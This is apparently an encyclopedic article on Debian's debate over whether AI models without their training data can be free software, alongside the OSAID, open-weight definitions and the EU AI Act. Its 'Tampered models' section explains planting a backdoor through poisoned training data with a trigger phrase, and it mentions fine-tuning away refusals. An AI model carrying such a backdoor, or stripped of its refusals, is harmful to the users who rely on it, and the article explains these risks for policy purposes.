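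The two tests also give different answers when the author has deleted the data. Under the GPL's definition, one could argue that the weights must be the preferred form because nobody, including the author, has any other. Allbery disagrees, arguing that source "should mean more than a theoretically even footing with upstream", where "upstream" is Debian's word for the people who wrote the software. The case is probably common. In another message, Allbery expected some authors to discard training data, much as programmers discard a compiler's temporary files. Debian would have to persuade them to keep it, and it has long experience of telling authors that it wants all of the source.

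Aigars Mahinovs, who was drafting a rival option, objected that people adapt models by working directly on the finished weights. Allbery compared this to using a library, which is ready-made code that other programs call. Hardly anyone wants to modify libc, the basic library of a Linux system, but Debian would not ship it without source, because sometimes somebody does. The comparison is imperfect, since fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while calling libc does not change it. But it does show that a rarer activity can need the source even when a common and useful one does not.

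Allbery also distrusted the idea that models are too different from programs for the usual rule to apply, because it was "appealingly convenient". Treating training data as source is very impractical, so everyone has a motive to find reasons why they are not source. Allbery would prefer Debian to admit that it probably cannot, in general, handle training data the way it handles source code, and then decide what to do about it.

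### Tampered models

Allbery's second concern is that somebody may have doctored the model. A person who controls a small part of the training data can plant a back door, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular kind of input. For example, a spammer could slip a few hundred messages into the 50,000 emails, all containing the same odd phrase and labelled "not spam", and then use that phrase to get spam into any inbox the filter protects. Allbery also points out that companies have a financial motive to train models to describe their products favourably, or the products of anyone who pays them.

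The author of a free program can put advertising into it, but anyone else can take it out. In Allbery's view, publishing the training data preserves that right for models. People can search the data for planted material, using other models if the data are too large to read, and retrain at least the smaller models without it. With only the weights, they would have to reverse-engineer the model to find the tampering, which is much harder.

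However, a dishonest author could publish a clean dataset with a doctored model. The published emails would look fine because the author had removed the spammer's messages. To detect the tampering, someone would have to retrain the filter on those emails and compare the result with the published weights. So the data protect users against a careless author who missed the planted messages, but they help against a dishonest author only if other people can rebuild the model. Pappacoda made a related point in the SFSCON talk, describing reproducible builds as one part of getting software safely to users who have good reason to distrust its author.

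### The consent of authors

The third concern, which takes up most of Allbery's message, is about the people whose works went into the model. Allbery sees copyright as a flawed but worthwhile bargain. Creators control their work for a limited time, which Allbery thinks is much too long, and then it belongs to everyone. In the meantime, humans may learn from it. Some developers had argued that a computer that learns from novels is only doing what novelists do. Allbery replied that laws written for human capabilities can fail badly when a corporation automates the same activity at scale, and that no one owes computers the special treatment people deserve.

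Allbery doesn't object to all training without permission. Training an image classifier to recognise cats takes very little from each photograph and doesn't compete with the photographers, so Allbery thinks it is probably fair use. But without the photographers' consent, nobody can redistribute their pictures under a free licence, so the model has no source and isn't free software. Allbery thinks large language models are worse because their makers extract much more from each work and aim to produce similar works. Allbery considers it unethical to train them without the authors' permission, except for private use, and doesn't accept letting authors opt out as a substitute for asking them.

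A model can also be trained with consent and not be free. A novelist might sell a company the right to train on a book but not to publish it. Allbery sees nothing wrong with that, but the resulting model would still not belong in main.

The concern about consent is the weakest of the three as a reading of the guidelines. The cat classifier fails because its source is missing, which is the first concern. The guidelines do not otherwise require consent from the people whose works influenced a program, and Allbery presents the consent argument as a moral position that others need not share. But the argument would apply equally if Debian decided that weights are source. The free software community establishes consent through licences, so a developer who shared Allbery's view would still want to see the licences of the training data.

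### How free the data must be

Bruce Perens, who drafted the guidelines, also thinks that training data are source code. He told The New Stack, in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), that the old Open Source Definition "can be applied to AI" and that the Initiative should have published a procedure for applying it. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes the procedure he suggests, which requires both the software that runs the system and the training data, as the model's source code, to meet the definition.

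Perens's opinion carries some weight on what the words "source code" were meant to do, though one author's later view doesn't bind Debian. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, gives the same reason as Zhou, that the data are how "the model gets programmed". FOSS Force thought Perens's formula was too general to be of much use because it doesn't address the practical problems with training data. Perens had noticed one of these problems. If training data count as source code, a spam filter's source code changes every time the filter learns from a message its user marks.

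The Free Software Foundation also requires free training data before it will call a machine-learning application free. According to FOSS Force, it accepts that a model's makers may have a good moral reason to keep the data private, as with patients' medical records. A hospital could be justified in using such a model to diagnose disease, but the model would still be non-free. Allbery similarly says that non-free does not mean evil, and that Debian can leave a good and useful work outside its system without condemning it.

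Thorsten Glaser thought that Zhou's proposal did not go far enough. In April 2025 Glaser posted a *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, followed by a second version in May. Both rest on the argument that a model is a lossy compression of the works it was trained on.

| | Zhou's Proposal A | Glaser's second version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | must come with the model | must be available, auditable and under free licences |
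| Training software | must come with the model | must be in main |
| Rebuilding | no separate test | train the model while building the package, or show that a rebuild gives an effectively identical model |
| Place for models that fail | outside main; non-free left open | non-free only if the author obtained the works legally and honoured their licences |
| Text and code that the model writes | no rule | no freer than the model |

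Zhou and Glaser differ less over the licensing of data than their texts suggest. Proposal A doesn't mention the data's licence, but if the data are source code, Zhou's view also requires them to be free, because everything in main has to be. The two differ more over non-free. Suppose the author of the spam filter never asked the 50,000 senders for permission. Debian might still host the filter in non-free under Zhou's text, but could not host it at all under Glaser's if the author needed that permission. Even a filter that passed would need a copyright file with the notices from all its training inputs, which in this case would include notices from thousands of private correspondents and many spammers.

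Glaser made some allowances. Debian would not have to train the model each time it built the package, and a rebuilt model would not have to match the original bit for bit, as long as experts could find no functional difference. Packages that had contained the same model since before 2020 would get four extra years before the problem could hold up a Debian release. In a comment on LWN, Glaser wrote that a model trained on non-free data belongs in non-free, not in contrib.

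The rule about output is the hardest to defend. In February 2026 a developer objected that it would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and the compiler project LLVM, along with everything that depends on them, presumably because their contributors already use AI tools. Debian could not exist without the kernel. But the objection doesn't affect the claim that training data are source, and Glaser could drop the rule and keep everything else.

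### The price of the rule

In another appendix on Debian's website, Zhou conceded that under this view "nearly no existing AI model that is useful enough" could enter main, and that people would criticise Debian as too conservative. But Zhou added that users were used to downloading models from the internet and could keep doing so, and that Debian's mirrors would not have to host packages of ten gigabytes or more.

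Zhou described another difficulty as a temporary paradox. When the free software movement began, individuals could write a program as good as Emacs and then define their own work as free software. Communities cannot easily train large models today, so they may define "free software AI" without being able to produce any that is useful enough.

Supporters of the proposal had two replies. In one, a participant recalled Debian's part in the 2000 relicensing of Qt, a widely used software library, and concluded that "there are battles we can win". But Qt's owner only had to change the licence on its own code. A company that trained a model on other people's books cannot release those books under a free licence, even if Debian persuades it to try.

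The other reply is that models differ greatly in size. In the SFSCON talk of November 2025, Pappacoda agreed that large language models are too big for Debian to retrain at present, but pointed out that most of the difficulty depends on scale. The llm.c project had trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, in 20 minutes. GPT-2's original dataset was 40 gigabytes, while Debian's largest package is one gigabyte. TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for training very small models, is about two gigabytes. Pappacoda argued that Debian should concentrate on models that match its values. Debian would then have some models to ship, but not the ones most people mean when they talk about AI.

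### The withdrawal, and what has happened since

Zhou called off the vote on 8 May 2025 because the community was "underprepared" (*withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou 2025). People with other views had too little time to write their own options, and a vote with only one real choice would convince fewer people. Many developers were also unsure how the resolution would affect packages already in Debian. Zhou planned to scan the archive for files that might contain models, and to plant a back door in a small neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Anyone who believed weights were the preferred form for modification could then try to repair the network by editing them. Zhou expected this to take a couple of months.

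The withdrawal was conditional, and Proposal A would return to the ballot if a rival option suddenly found enough sponsors. Sam Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew one rival the same day to make an accidental vote less likely, even though the option lacked sponsors. Hartman also apologised to Zhou that the rest of the project was not ready. The Project Secretary, Kurt Roeckx, asked Zhou whether a new proposal would follow.

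In February 2026, while developers were discussing AI-written contributions, Glaser resubmitted the counter-proposal and offered to work with a colleague who wanted gentler rules for non-free. The counter-proposal was not on the ballot in Debian's August vote on AI tools, where even the proposed ban expressly left out "AI-related software". The winning statement allows contributors to use the tools if they take responsibility for the result. *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the project took no position on whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's output. The project also declined to decide whether the output derives from copyrighted works, which Glaser's text takes as its premise. Contributors may now do what Glaser's rule on output would often have prevented, but the status of models without training data has not changed.

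The vote is also a poor guide to how a ballot on models would go. Of Zhou's eight sponsors, Kastner, Röhling and Urlichs also sponsored the permissive statement that won, while Pappacoda sponsored one asking everybody to reject large language models as far as practical. Developers sometimes sponsor an option just to get it onto the ballot, but it seems people can welcome AI tools and still want the training data.

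After the result, a participant quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides* suggested that the next discussion should distinguish local models from cloud models, because people can better control the training data and "the Freeness of the thing" when a model runs on their own computer. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have put a new proposal on models to the developers.

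## The view that weights can themselves be the source

In the first week of May 2025, the Debian developers Sam Hartman and Aigars Mahinovs each put forward an alternative to Zhou's proposal. Both alternatives would let some models into main without their training data.

### What a model's makers actually do

Hartman began with how Debian treats ordinary packages. To find a package's preferred form for modification, Hartman wrote in *A Different Take on AI* (2025), Debian looks at what the people who work on it do when they change it, and generally accepts that. Hartman's draft option, *Proposal Alternative* (2025), extends this practice to models. If people can modify a model in practice and its licence is free, Hartman thinks it satisfies guideline 2. The option gives three examples of a possible preferred form:

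- the original training data
- a base model (a general model that others build on) plus the data for any fine-tuning, especially if users can swap in another base model
- a finished model plus the tools for further fine-tuning, if its makers really do change it that way

The last sentence of the option guards against abuse by ruling out any form as the preferred one if the makers keep a better one private. Suppose the spam filter's author corrects it by training the finished weights on new messages and no longer needs the original 50,000 emails. The weights and the program that adjusts them could then be source. If the author instead keeps the emails and retrains the filter from them every month, the weights are not source.

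This view is attractive because it keeps the definition Debian already uses. Debian rejects compressed JavaScript because no programmer would choose to edit it. If developers would choose to work on a model's weights, the same reasoning makes the weights source code. Hartman disagreed with the claim that developers would start from the original training data if they had it. In Hartman's experience, training costs so much that people often prefer to modify the existing model, particularly a large language model. Hartman suspected that further training would also work for the backgammon program gnubg, and possibly for Tesseract, which reads text from images.

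Hartman also rejected Allbery's comparison of fine-tuning to using a library. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights reminded Hartman more of Smalltalk and LambdaMOO, two systems that people change from the inside while they run. A Smalltalk programmer saves the whole state of the running program, and the next programmer carries on from there. The saved state is both the product and the thing people modify, as weights are. But programmers can read the code inside a Smalltalk system, and nobody can read weights that way. Hartman's other comparison, between LoRA's extra weights and the patches in guideline 4, is weaker because guideline 4 lets an author insist on separate patches, but users still get the source that the patches apply to.

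Bill Allombert (2025) objected that without the training data, nobody knows what is inside a model, and it might generate back doors or copyrighted material. Hartman replied that Debian had accepted even x86 machine code, the raw instructions for a processor, as a preferred form, and that inspection had never been at the core of the guidelines. People who can modify ordinary software can usually also inspect it to some extent. They may be able to modify a model without being able to inspect it, and Hartman thinks modification is what Debian has historically protected. Hartman is right that the guidelines don't mention inspection, but Allombert's worry is still a good reason not to install a model.

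The weakness of Hartman's option is that it depends on facts outsiders can't see. A company could publish fine-tuning tools while its own engineers keep the training data and use it to train each new version. Debian would have to trust the company's account or assume that it retrains from private data. If Debian assumed that, many models from large companies would fail, so the option may allow fewer models than it seems to.

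### A description of the data as the source

Mahinovs first suggested that Debian simply endorse the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Hartman was concerned that the definition relies on the "four freedoms", which have no formal role in Debian's guidelines, and that it refers to the Open Source Definition for licences. Hartman was also concerned that a description of the training data does not guarantee that anyone can modify the model in practice. Hartman ranked the idea below further discussion but above Zhou's proposal, and offered to sponsor it anyway.

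Mahinovs then wrote a separate option, *Draft* (2025), which declares that the source is "Training Data Information", a term based on the OSAID, and not the training data themselves. It classes the data as an "intermediate build artifact", like the temporary files a compiler makes while building a program. Every model would need complete Training Data Information. If rebuilding the model is impractical or too expensive, its authors would also have to provide a way to modify it directly, which addresses Hartman's third concern.

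The idea makes most sense when a script collects the data. Mahinovs described a language model with a script that downloads and formats all its training text. Debian may not redistribute the text, but anyone can run the script, or edit it to add and remove sources. Mahinovs asked whether developers would prefer the raw text to such a script, and whether the data could still be the preferred form if retraining required 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a month. Zacchiroli was sympathetic but thought Mahinovs was pushing the argument too far. Zacchiroli agreed that people can make most changes to big models from the weights, but said the most general changes require the full dataset and the programs that process it.

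A description of the training data is a poorer substitute for the data itself when people have labelled it by hand. The author of the spam filter marked each of the 50,000 emails as spam or not spam. A script might collect the emails again, but it could not recover those decisions. A compiler's temporary files contain no such decisions, so deleting them loses nothing.

Mahinovs also relied on the legal claim that a model is a derivative work of the training program but not of the training data. Glaser's counter-proposal assumes the opposite. Mahinovs accepted that court decisions might require changes to the draft, for example to deal with models that repeat their training data.

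Clint Adams proposed a hard case in which an accessibility tool moves the mouse pointer by tracking the user's face, using models trained on 75 gigabytes of images from Disney films. The people who trained the models won't release the images for fear of a lawsuit. Simon Josefsson concluded that Mahinovs's option would allow the tool and its models into main if a skilled person could create an equivalent model from a description. Josefsson did not want that outcome but thought it consistent with how Debian already treats firmware and some other files without source.

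Mahinovs pointed out that the option would still be stricter than current practice, because authors would have to document how to gather and process the data.

### Where the two options differ

Hartman thought Mahinovs's text dealt better with data that nobody may distribute, while Hartman's own text let authors be "more sloppy" as long as people could modify the model. Hartman saw this leniency as a virtue. Debian does not call a program non-free because its build instructions are full of mistakes, and Hartman worried that detailed rules about data information would impose a minimum standard of quality.

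The table applies the two texts to the spam filter, assuming a free licence.

| What the author does | Hartman's option | Mahinovs's option |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the weights and fine-tuning tools, but has deleted the emails and has no description of them | free, if the author also modifies the filter by fine-tuning | not free |
| Releases the weights, fine-tuning tools and a complete description, but keeps the emails private | probably not free | free |
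| Releases the weights and nothing else | not free without the tools to modify them | not free |

Hartman sponsored Mahinovs's option and saw no need to merge the two texts, since Debian's voting system handles similar options well. Mahinovs asked the Project Secretary to treat the draft as a formal proposal, but Hartman saw too little support for either text.

### The spam filter that could never be free

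Hartman's best argument comes from rspamd, a mail filter Hartman uses that learns from the messages its users mark. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), Hartman pointed out that people who train such a filter are modifying a model, changing its weights without going back to the original messages. Hartman had not kept all of those messages. To publish the trained filter as free software, Hartman expected to include whatever messages remained, and thought the weights would be a reasonable preferred form for modification.

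Ansgar, another participant, noticed that the messages would also need a free licence, which neither spam nor ordinary mail comes with. Hartman admitted that this was a problem even under Hartman's own option. The filter could be free if Hartman had deleted the messages, but if Hartman had kept them, the archive team would have to decide whether they were a better form that the public lacked. An author could therefore make a non-free filter free by destroying data. Hartman later suggested removing the sentence about private forms and trusting the archive team to recognise bad faith. That would solve this problem but remove the option's main protection against companies that hold back something better.

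The larger argument is about what kinds of software can be free at all. Debian has often rejected programs because the copyright holder refused to grant rights they could have granted, or had kept poor records. In those cases, somebody else could write a free replacement. A spam filter, however, has to learn from spam, and the copyright holders of spam don't want to help anyone block it. Hartman thought a filter trained only on freely licensed messages would be much less effective. So on the strict view, an author can never get a good trained filter into main, even by doing everything possible to make it free. When Allbery wrote that such a filter could not be free software, Hartman's immediate reaction was "If that's true, then software freedom is wrong."

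Mahinovs gave virus detection as a parallel. A virus detector is trained on millions of viruses. The people who wrote them will not consent, and hardly anyone thinks their copyright should stop people from sharing the detector.

Allbery accepted the consequence, arguing that Debian does not have to distribute every kind of software and data. Allbery also had a trained spam database and saw nothing immoral in it, but did not consider it free software. Allbery did not consider Debian's own bug database and mailing-list archives free either, because their licensing is too unclear. Allbery was also wary of authors who delete their data on purpose. Debian has made exceptions for files whose source was lost, but it would be very unlikely to accept a compiled program whose author had destroyed the source to make the program count as free.

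Debian already has a test case for this dispute in crm114, a mail classifier it distributes without a trained model. In *untrained models can still be useful*, jond (2025) describes filtering mail with it for years and finding that it becomes useful very quickly, even though users start from nothing. The strict rule therefore allows spam filters in main, but not ones that work on the first day. In the discussion around *Bayesian filters…* (mirabilos, 2025), mirabilos described training as just pressing a button when the filter makes a mistake. NYKevin answered that people would have to keep pressing it for days or weeks, while proprietary filters need only a few minutes of attention, and asked why free software should be forced to offer something worse.

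Allbery's position is less harsh for spam filtering than Hartman feared, because every user receives a steady supply of training data. It is much harsher for virus detection, because few users could collect enough viruses to train a detector, or would want to. Someone who needs a program to read scanned pages also would not want to label thousands of letters first. Another participant in *Proposal Alternative* worried that a strict rule could leave Debian without even small models for checking spelling and grammar.

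Zacchiroli doubted that the rule would protect anyone, because package maintainers would change their programs to download the models on first use, or give up on the packages. Users would end up with the same models but have worse security and no copy on Debian's mirrors. Allbery replied that the same argument would justify putting proprietary NVIDIA graphics drivers into main, since many users had needed those too. Allbery is right that usefulness does not make something free, but this does not fully answer Hartman's complaint that the rule can be impossible to meet. NVIDIA could have released the source of its drivers, whereas no author of a spam filter can release other people's mail under a free licence.

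Spam filters also complicate the argument about consent. Allbery found it a "tricky moral question" whether training a filter on Allbery's emails should require permission, and thought the answer depended on the use. Allbery contrasted the filter with a language model trained on every message Allbery had ever sent to a public list, in order to impersonate Allbery. Allbery saw copyright as the only tool available against that, but thought applying free software rules to training data might be "a bit of a heavy hammer". Mahinovs replied that fraud is illegal whatever software people use for it, just as downloading a pirated film does not make the download program illegal. That is a fair reply about fraud, but impersonation can be harmful without being fraudulent.

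### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* traces the project to the Open Source Definition's clause on source code, which is based on Debian's guideline 2. Nobody could clearly say what the preferred form for modifying an AI system was. The OSI now says this form has three parts, all of which the developer must provide.

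*Data information* must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including data that cannot legally be shared, and explain where the data came from and how they were obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered. The developer must also list all training data that are publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and state where to find them.

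*Code* means the complete source code for training and running the system, including the programs that processed the data, under an OSI-approved licence. The Open Source Definition never required a free compiler, but OSI argues that training code is different because, unlike compilers, it does not follow common standards.

*Parameters* are the weights and other settings that training produces. The developer must release them under OSI-approved terms. OSI writes "terms" rather than "licence" here because the law has not settled whether weights need a licence.

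The spam filter's author could keep the 50,000 emails private but would have to explain whose inboxes they came from, how they were chosen and what rule was used to identify spam. The author would also publish the training program, the scoring program and the weights. The hospital could then collect its own mail in the same way and train an equivalent filter.

OSI's answers sort training data into four classes, according to what the law allows.

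| Class of data | Example from the world of spam | What the developer owes users |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and share it | Messages under a free licence | The data themselves |
| Public: others can inspect it while it stays online | A public mailing-list archive | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | A commercial collection of spam | Full details of where to get it |
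| Unshareable: the developer may not pass it on, for example because it is private | The emails of a hospital's patients | A description detailed enough to build a similar dataset |

In its answers, OSI goes further than the definition by saying that open data "must be shared" and by including all legally shareable data in the preferred form. The definition requires a description of the data and lists of where to find them, but does not separately require the developer to supply the data. A reviewer who had only the definition might pass a developer who withheld data that anyone could legally have published. OSI also admits that public data can disappear as links break, which would leave users with only the description.

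The OSAID is also stricter than its critics sometimes suggest. OSI applies the same requirements to a complete system, a model or a file of weights, so "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and the code used to produce them. Weights published alone under the MIT licence therefore fail the OSAID, and they also fail Zhou's test.

### Which models passed

OSI's volunteers tested drafts of the definition on real systems, and the models that passed were some of the best documented.

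| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

At least some useful models can therefore pass, but the review was rough. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says in its report on the process that volunteers looked at 13 systems, mostly in May 2024, and that most of the volunteers could not finish because they could not find the documents. LLM360 certified its own models, and three of the four people who reviewed Pythia worked for EleutherAI, which made it. Someone asked in *Initial Report on Definition Validation* whether the reviewers had checked that a skilled person could rebuild a system, and the reply was that they had checked whether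 the components were available. OSI calls the results part of a learning process, not certifications, and does not intend to review individual systems in future.

The list also helped to shape the definition. In early 2024, working groups voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share four systems. Zhou and Zacchiroli both took part, in the group for Llama 2. The votes put training datasets in the "maybe required" category, and OSI admits that it drew the line between "maybe" and "likely" arbitrarily. OSI then tested whether a definition that didn't require the datasets would still include Pythia and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama, and it did. But OSI had decided in advance which result it wanted, so the test is poor evidence that the line is in the right place.

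### The critics and OSI's answers

According to Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, one critic, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that enforces the GPL, argues that data information falls short of the preferred form for modification. A substantially equivalent dataset is not the original one, so the OSAID does not require developers to make their work reproducible. OSI answers that the Open Source Definition never required reproducible builds either, but only made them possible, and that data information does the same for models. This answer works for reproducibility but not for the missing data, because a programmer who can't rebuild a free program exactly still has all of its source code to read and change.

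The Software Freedom Conservancy objects to the definition, but it advises free software projects not to "shun contributors" who choose to use AI systems based on language models. This advice comes from a 2026 policy statement that the Conservancy quotes on social media.

OSI and the Free Software Foundation disagree about medical models. The Foundation calls a model non-free if it learned from private patient records, while OSI wants open source AI to exist in medicine and wrote the exception for unshareable data partly for that purpose. They agree more about licences. Slashdot quotes a statement, apparently the Foundation's, that machine learning under a RAIL licence "most probably will be" unethical. According to the statement, restrictions on use do not stop anyone from using these licences to exercise power over users. OSI also requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

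OSI's broadest defence is that training data are not source code, because models acquire their abilities on their own and often behave in ways their makers cannot explain. This is unconvincing, because the small spam filter raises the same question about source even though people can predict and explain it well enough. OSI's practical argument is stronger. If OSI's definition required all the training data, open source AI could use only open data, which OSI thinks would confine it to a "tiny" niche. OSI also says other groups are welcome to set stricter rules, so Debian could do so without contradicting OSI, although Mahinovs thought that two definitions would make software freedom harder to understand in the long run.

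Hatta thinks that even the strictest current frameworks are too weak, because others may be unable to rebuild the same weights even when a developer publishes every input. Hatta would require reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the published inputs gets an identical file.

OSI is still discussing the definition. Hatta reports that OSI has made data governance its main priority for 2025 and 2026. On 21 October 2026, it held an Open Source AI Salon in Raleigh, North Carolina, to examine the definition's effects and shape how people apply it. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a November post titled in full "Shaping the OSAID, Together", describes the meeting as the first of a series. At the start of December, OSI's website still listed version 1.0 of the definition.

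## The view that open weights need a definition of their own

Zhou, Hartman and Mahinovs disagree about whether a model without its training data can be free software. Another group thinks such a release should have a different name, with rules about who may use that name. Debian's guidelines would still define free software, and a second text would define open-weight AI.

The Open Source Alliance, a group that Sam Johnston convened, argues that open weights need their own definition. Johnston agrees with Zhou about source, saying in the press release for the group's draft, *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* (2025), that "for AI, the data is the source". Zhou concluded that Debian should keep models without data out of main, but Johnston thinks they need another label. That label protects the freedoms to use and share a model, but not necessarily the freedoms to study and modify it. Users can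 watch how the model responds and fine-tune it on new data, but they cannot fully remove data it was trained on. So the hospital could run, share and adjust the spam filter, but could not fully remove one patient's letters from it. The Alliance expects many users to accept this, just as many accept proprietary software.

### The Open Weight Definition beside the guidelines

According to OpenWeight's own page, *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, the drafters changed as little of the Open Source Definition as they could. The Open Source Definition came from Debian's guidelines, so the OWD's ten criteria match those guidelines almost one for one. Belshaw's *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?* reprints the ten criteria in full.

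| | Debian guideline | OWD criterion | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No ban on selling or giving away the software in a collection, and no royalty | The same for weights | Only the object |
| 2 | The program must include source code | The product must include the weights, or a well-publicised way to get them for no more than the cost of copying | Weights replace source code |
| 3 | Changed versions allowed, under the original terms | The same for weights | Only the object |
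| 4 | The author may insist on separate patches or a new name | The licence must explicitly permit sharing modified weights, and may require a new name or version number | The patch option is gone |
| 5 | No discrimination against persons or groups | The same | Nothing |
| 6 | No discrimination against fields of use | The same for weights | Only the object |
| 7 | Rights pass to everyone, with no further licence | The same for weights | Only the object |
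| 8 | Rights may not depend on being part of Debian | Rights may not depend on being part of any particular distribution | Wider, as in the Open Source Definition |
| 9 | No conditions on other software on the same disc | No conditions on other components, including other models | The example |
| 10 | The GPL, BSD and Artistic licences are examples | No term may depend on one technology or style of interface | A different subject, taken from the Open Source Definition |

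The important change is in the second row. The Open Source Definition requires the form in which a programmer would *modify* the program, whereas the OWD requires "the actual form in which a practitioner would use the weights". A compiled program would meet a rule like the OWD's, since people use programs in compiled form. The draft therefore replaces the requirement for source with one for the finished product, rather than treating weights as source.

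The rest of the second criterion stops publishers from releasing something worse than the product. They may not scramble the weights, and they must clearly mark versions compressed by storing each number less precisely. The draft also disallows "intermediate forms such as training checkpoints", which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Presumably this is to stop publishers from passing off a half-trained model as the finished one. As worded, it might also discourage people from publishing checkpoints alongside the final weights, although researchers use checkpoints to study how a model learns.

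The draft OWD is stricter than Debian about modification in one way, because it would not let an author insist that people share their fine-tuning as a separate file, which Guideline 4 allows. It is laxer in another, because it guarantees only legal permission to modify. The publisher does not have to supply training code, or even the program that runs the model. The spam filter's author could publish only a list of words and their weights under the MIT licence, and the filter would be "Open Weight". Hartman's option would reject that release because nobody has the tools to change it.

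DeepSeek V4 Pro would pass the OWD's criteria on persons and fields of use and Llama 4 would fail them, as they do under Debian's licence rules. So the draft defines "open weight" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, since people often apply the term to Llama.

The Alliance promised a final version for the AI Action Summit in Paris and presented the definition there on 11 February 2025. The project's page still labels it "Draft v0.1", and no later version seems to exist. FOSS Force called the definition the most thorough so far, though more theoretical than practical.

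### Meeker's proposal and the Open Source Initiative's view

The licensing lawyer Heather Meeker had started a similar project in 2023 with OSS Capital, an investment firm. Meeker's reasons were different from Johnston's. Johnston thinks a model has a source that its publisher has withheld. *Open Weights*, the page of Meeker's Open-Weights project, argues that people confuse two kinds of thing when they apply open source principles to weights. Programmers can read and debug source code, but not weights. People can run and share weights, but studying and changing them is difficult or "functionally impossible". The page overstates the difficulty of changing weights, since fine-tuning changes them.

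Meeker's *Toward an Open Weights Definition* deliberately left out privacy, ethics and the clearing of rights in training data, because Meeker thought developers needed a definition soon and those subjects would take time. Meeker expected the hardest part to be deciding what a publisher must disclose for the weights to count as open. The project also wrote a licence, the *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0*, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces. It permits everything that would otherwise infringe the licensor's rights, so it works whether or not copyright covers weights. People who modify the weights may choose their own terms, and the project planned no version requiring them to share their changes.

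Meeker's definition is much easier to apply because it leaves out data rights, so a reviewer doesn't have to ask where the spam filter's 50,000 training emails came from. But if a court decided that the filter contained the senders' copyrighted text, the filter could meet Meeker's definition and still be unlawful to copy. A company choosing a model might accept that risk more readily than Debian and its volunteer mirrors would.

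The Open Source Initiative credits Meeker's work on its page about open weights, but treats open-weight models as a compromise, perhaps a "lesser evil" than proprietary ones. It considers them good enough for some low-stakes uses but not for healthcare, self-driving cars or decisions about loans and insurance, where people may need to know how the model was built. The spam filter could be a low-stakes use or a high-stakes one, depending on what happens to a patient whose message it deletes.

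By September 2026, many businesses had publicly supported open weights. Katie Steen-James responded in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). Steen-James agrees that open-weight models give people more choice than closed ones, because users can run them on their own machines and keep control of the data they fine-tune with. But users cannot fully study these models. In Steen-James's example, researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They could not have done this with the weights alone.

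The Initiative is not quite consistent about the term. Its page describes open weights as shared under an approved licence. Steen-James classifies models as closed, open-weight or open source by which components people can get, without mentioning the licence. Llama 4 would count as open-weight under the second description but not the first.

### Definitions by access and by licence

People who worry about misuse have good reason to ignore the licence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, calls a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights. A malicious user can then fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Meta's acceptable use policy is unlikely to deter them. Özcan and colleagues also define the term by access, which they consider a more pressing concern for governance than legal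 restrictions.

The Safety Report sets out seven levels of access. At the first four, from fully closed models to ones that customers can fine-tune through the company's servers, the weights stay with the company. The fifth level covers open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. At the sixth, which includes BigScience's BLOOM, people can also download the data and code, but the licence restricts use. The seventh level has no restrictions on use.

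In May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding set of terms that gives the licence more importance. They sort models into four tiers:

- *Open Source AI with Open Data*: weights, the code to train and run the model, and all training data, under an open source licence
- *Open Source AI*: the same, except that a detailed description may replace data that the developer legally or technically cannot share
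- *Open Weights AI*: weights and the code to run the model, under an open source licence
- *Weights Available AI*: weights and the code to run the model, under a licence that restricts use

The Open Source Initiative, which helped draft the document over three months, points out that the second tier is stricter about withholding data than its own Open Source AI Definition.

The two schemes rank BLOOM and DeepSeek R1 in opposite orders. The Safety Report puts BLOOM above R1 because BigScience released more of it. Under the G7's scheme, R1 would be Open Weights AI because it has an MIT licence, while BLOOM would fall in the bottom tier because of its restrictions on use. Debian's licence guidelines lead to the same result as the G7's scheme. A researcher who wants to know what data BLOOM was trained on would prefer the Safety Report's order.

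### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The answer has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and lifts some of those duties for open source releases. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a provider qualifies if its licence allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution" and it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* that under the guidelines a licence missing any one of those rights is not free and open-source.

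A provider that qualifies does not have to:

- keep technical documentation ready for the regulators
- prepare information for companies that build the model into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere

An open model's provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The most powerful open models may therefore not be exempt, however free their licences are.

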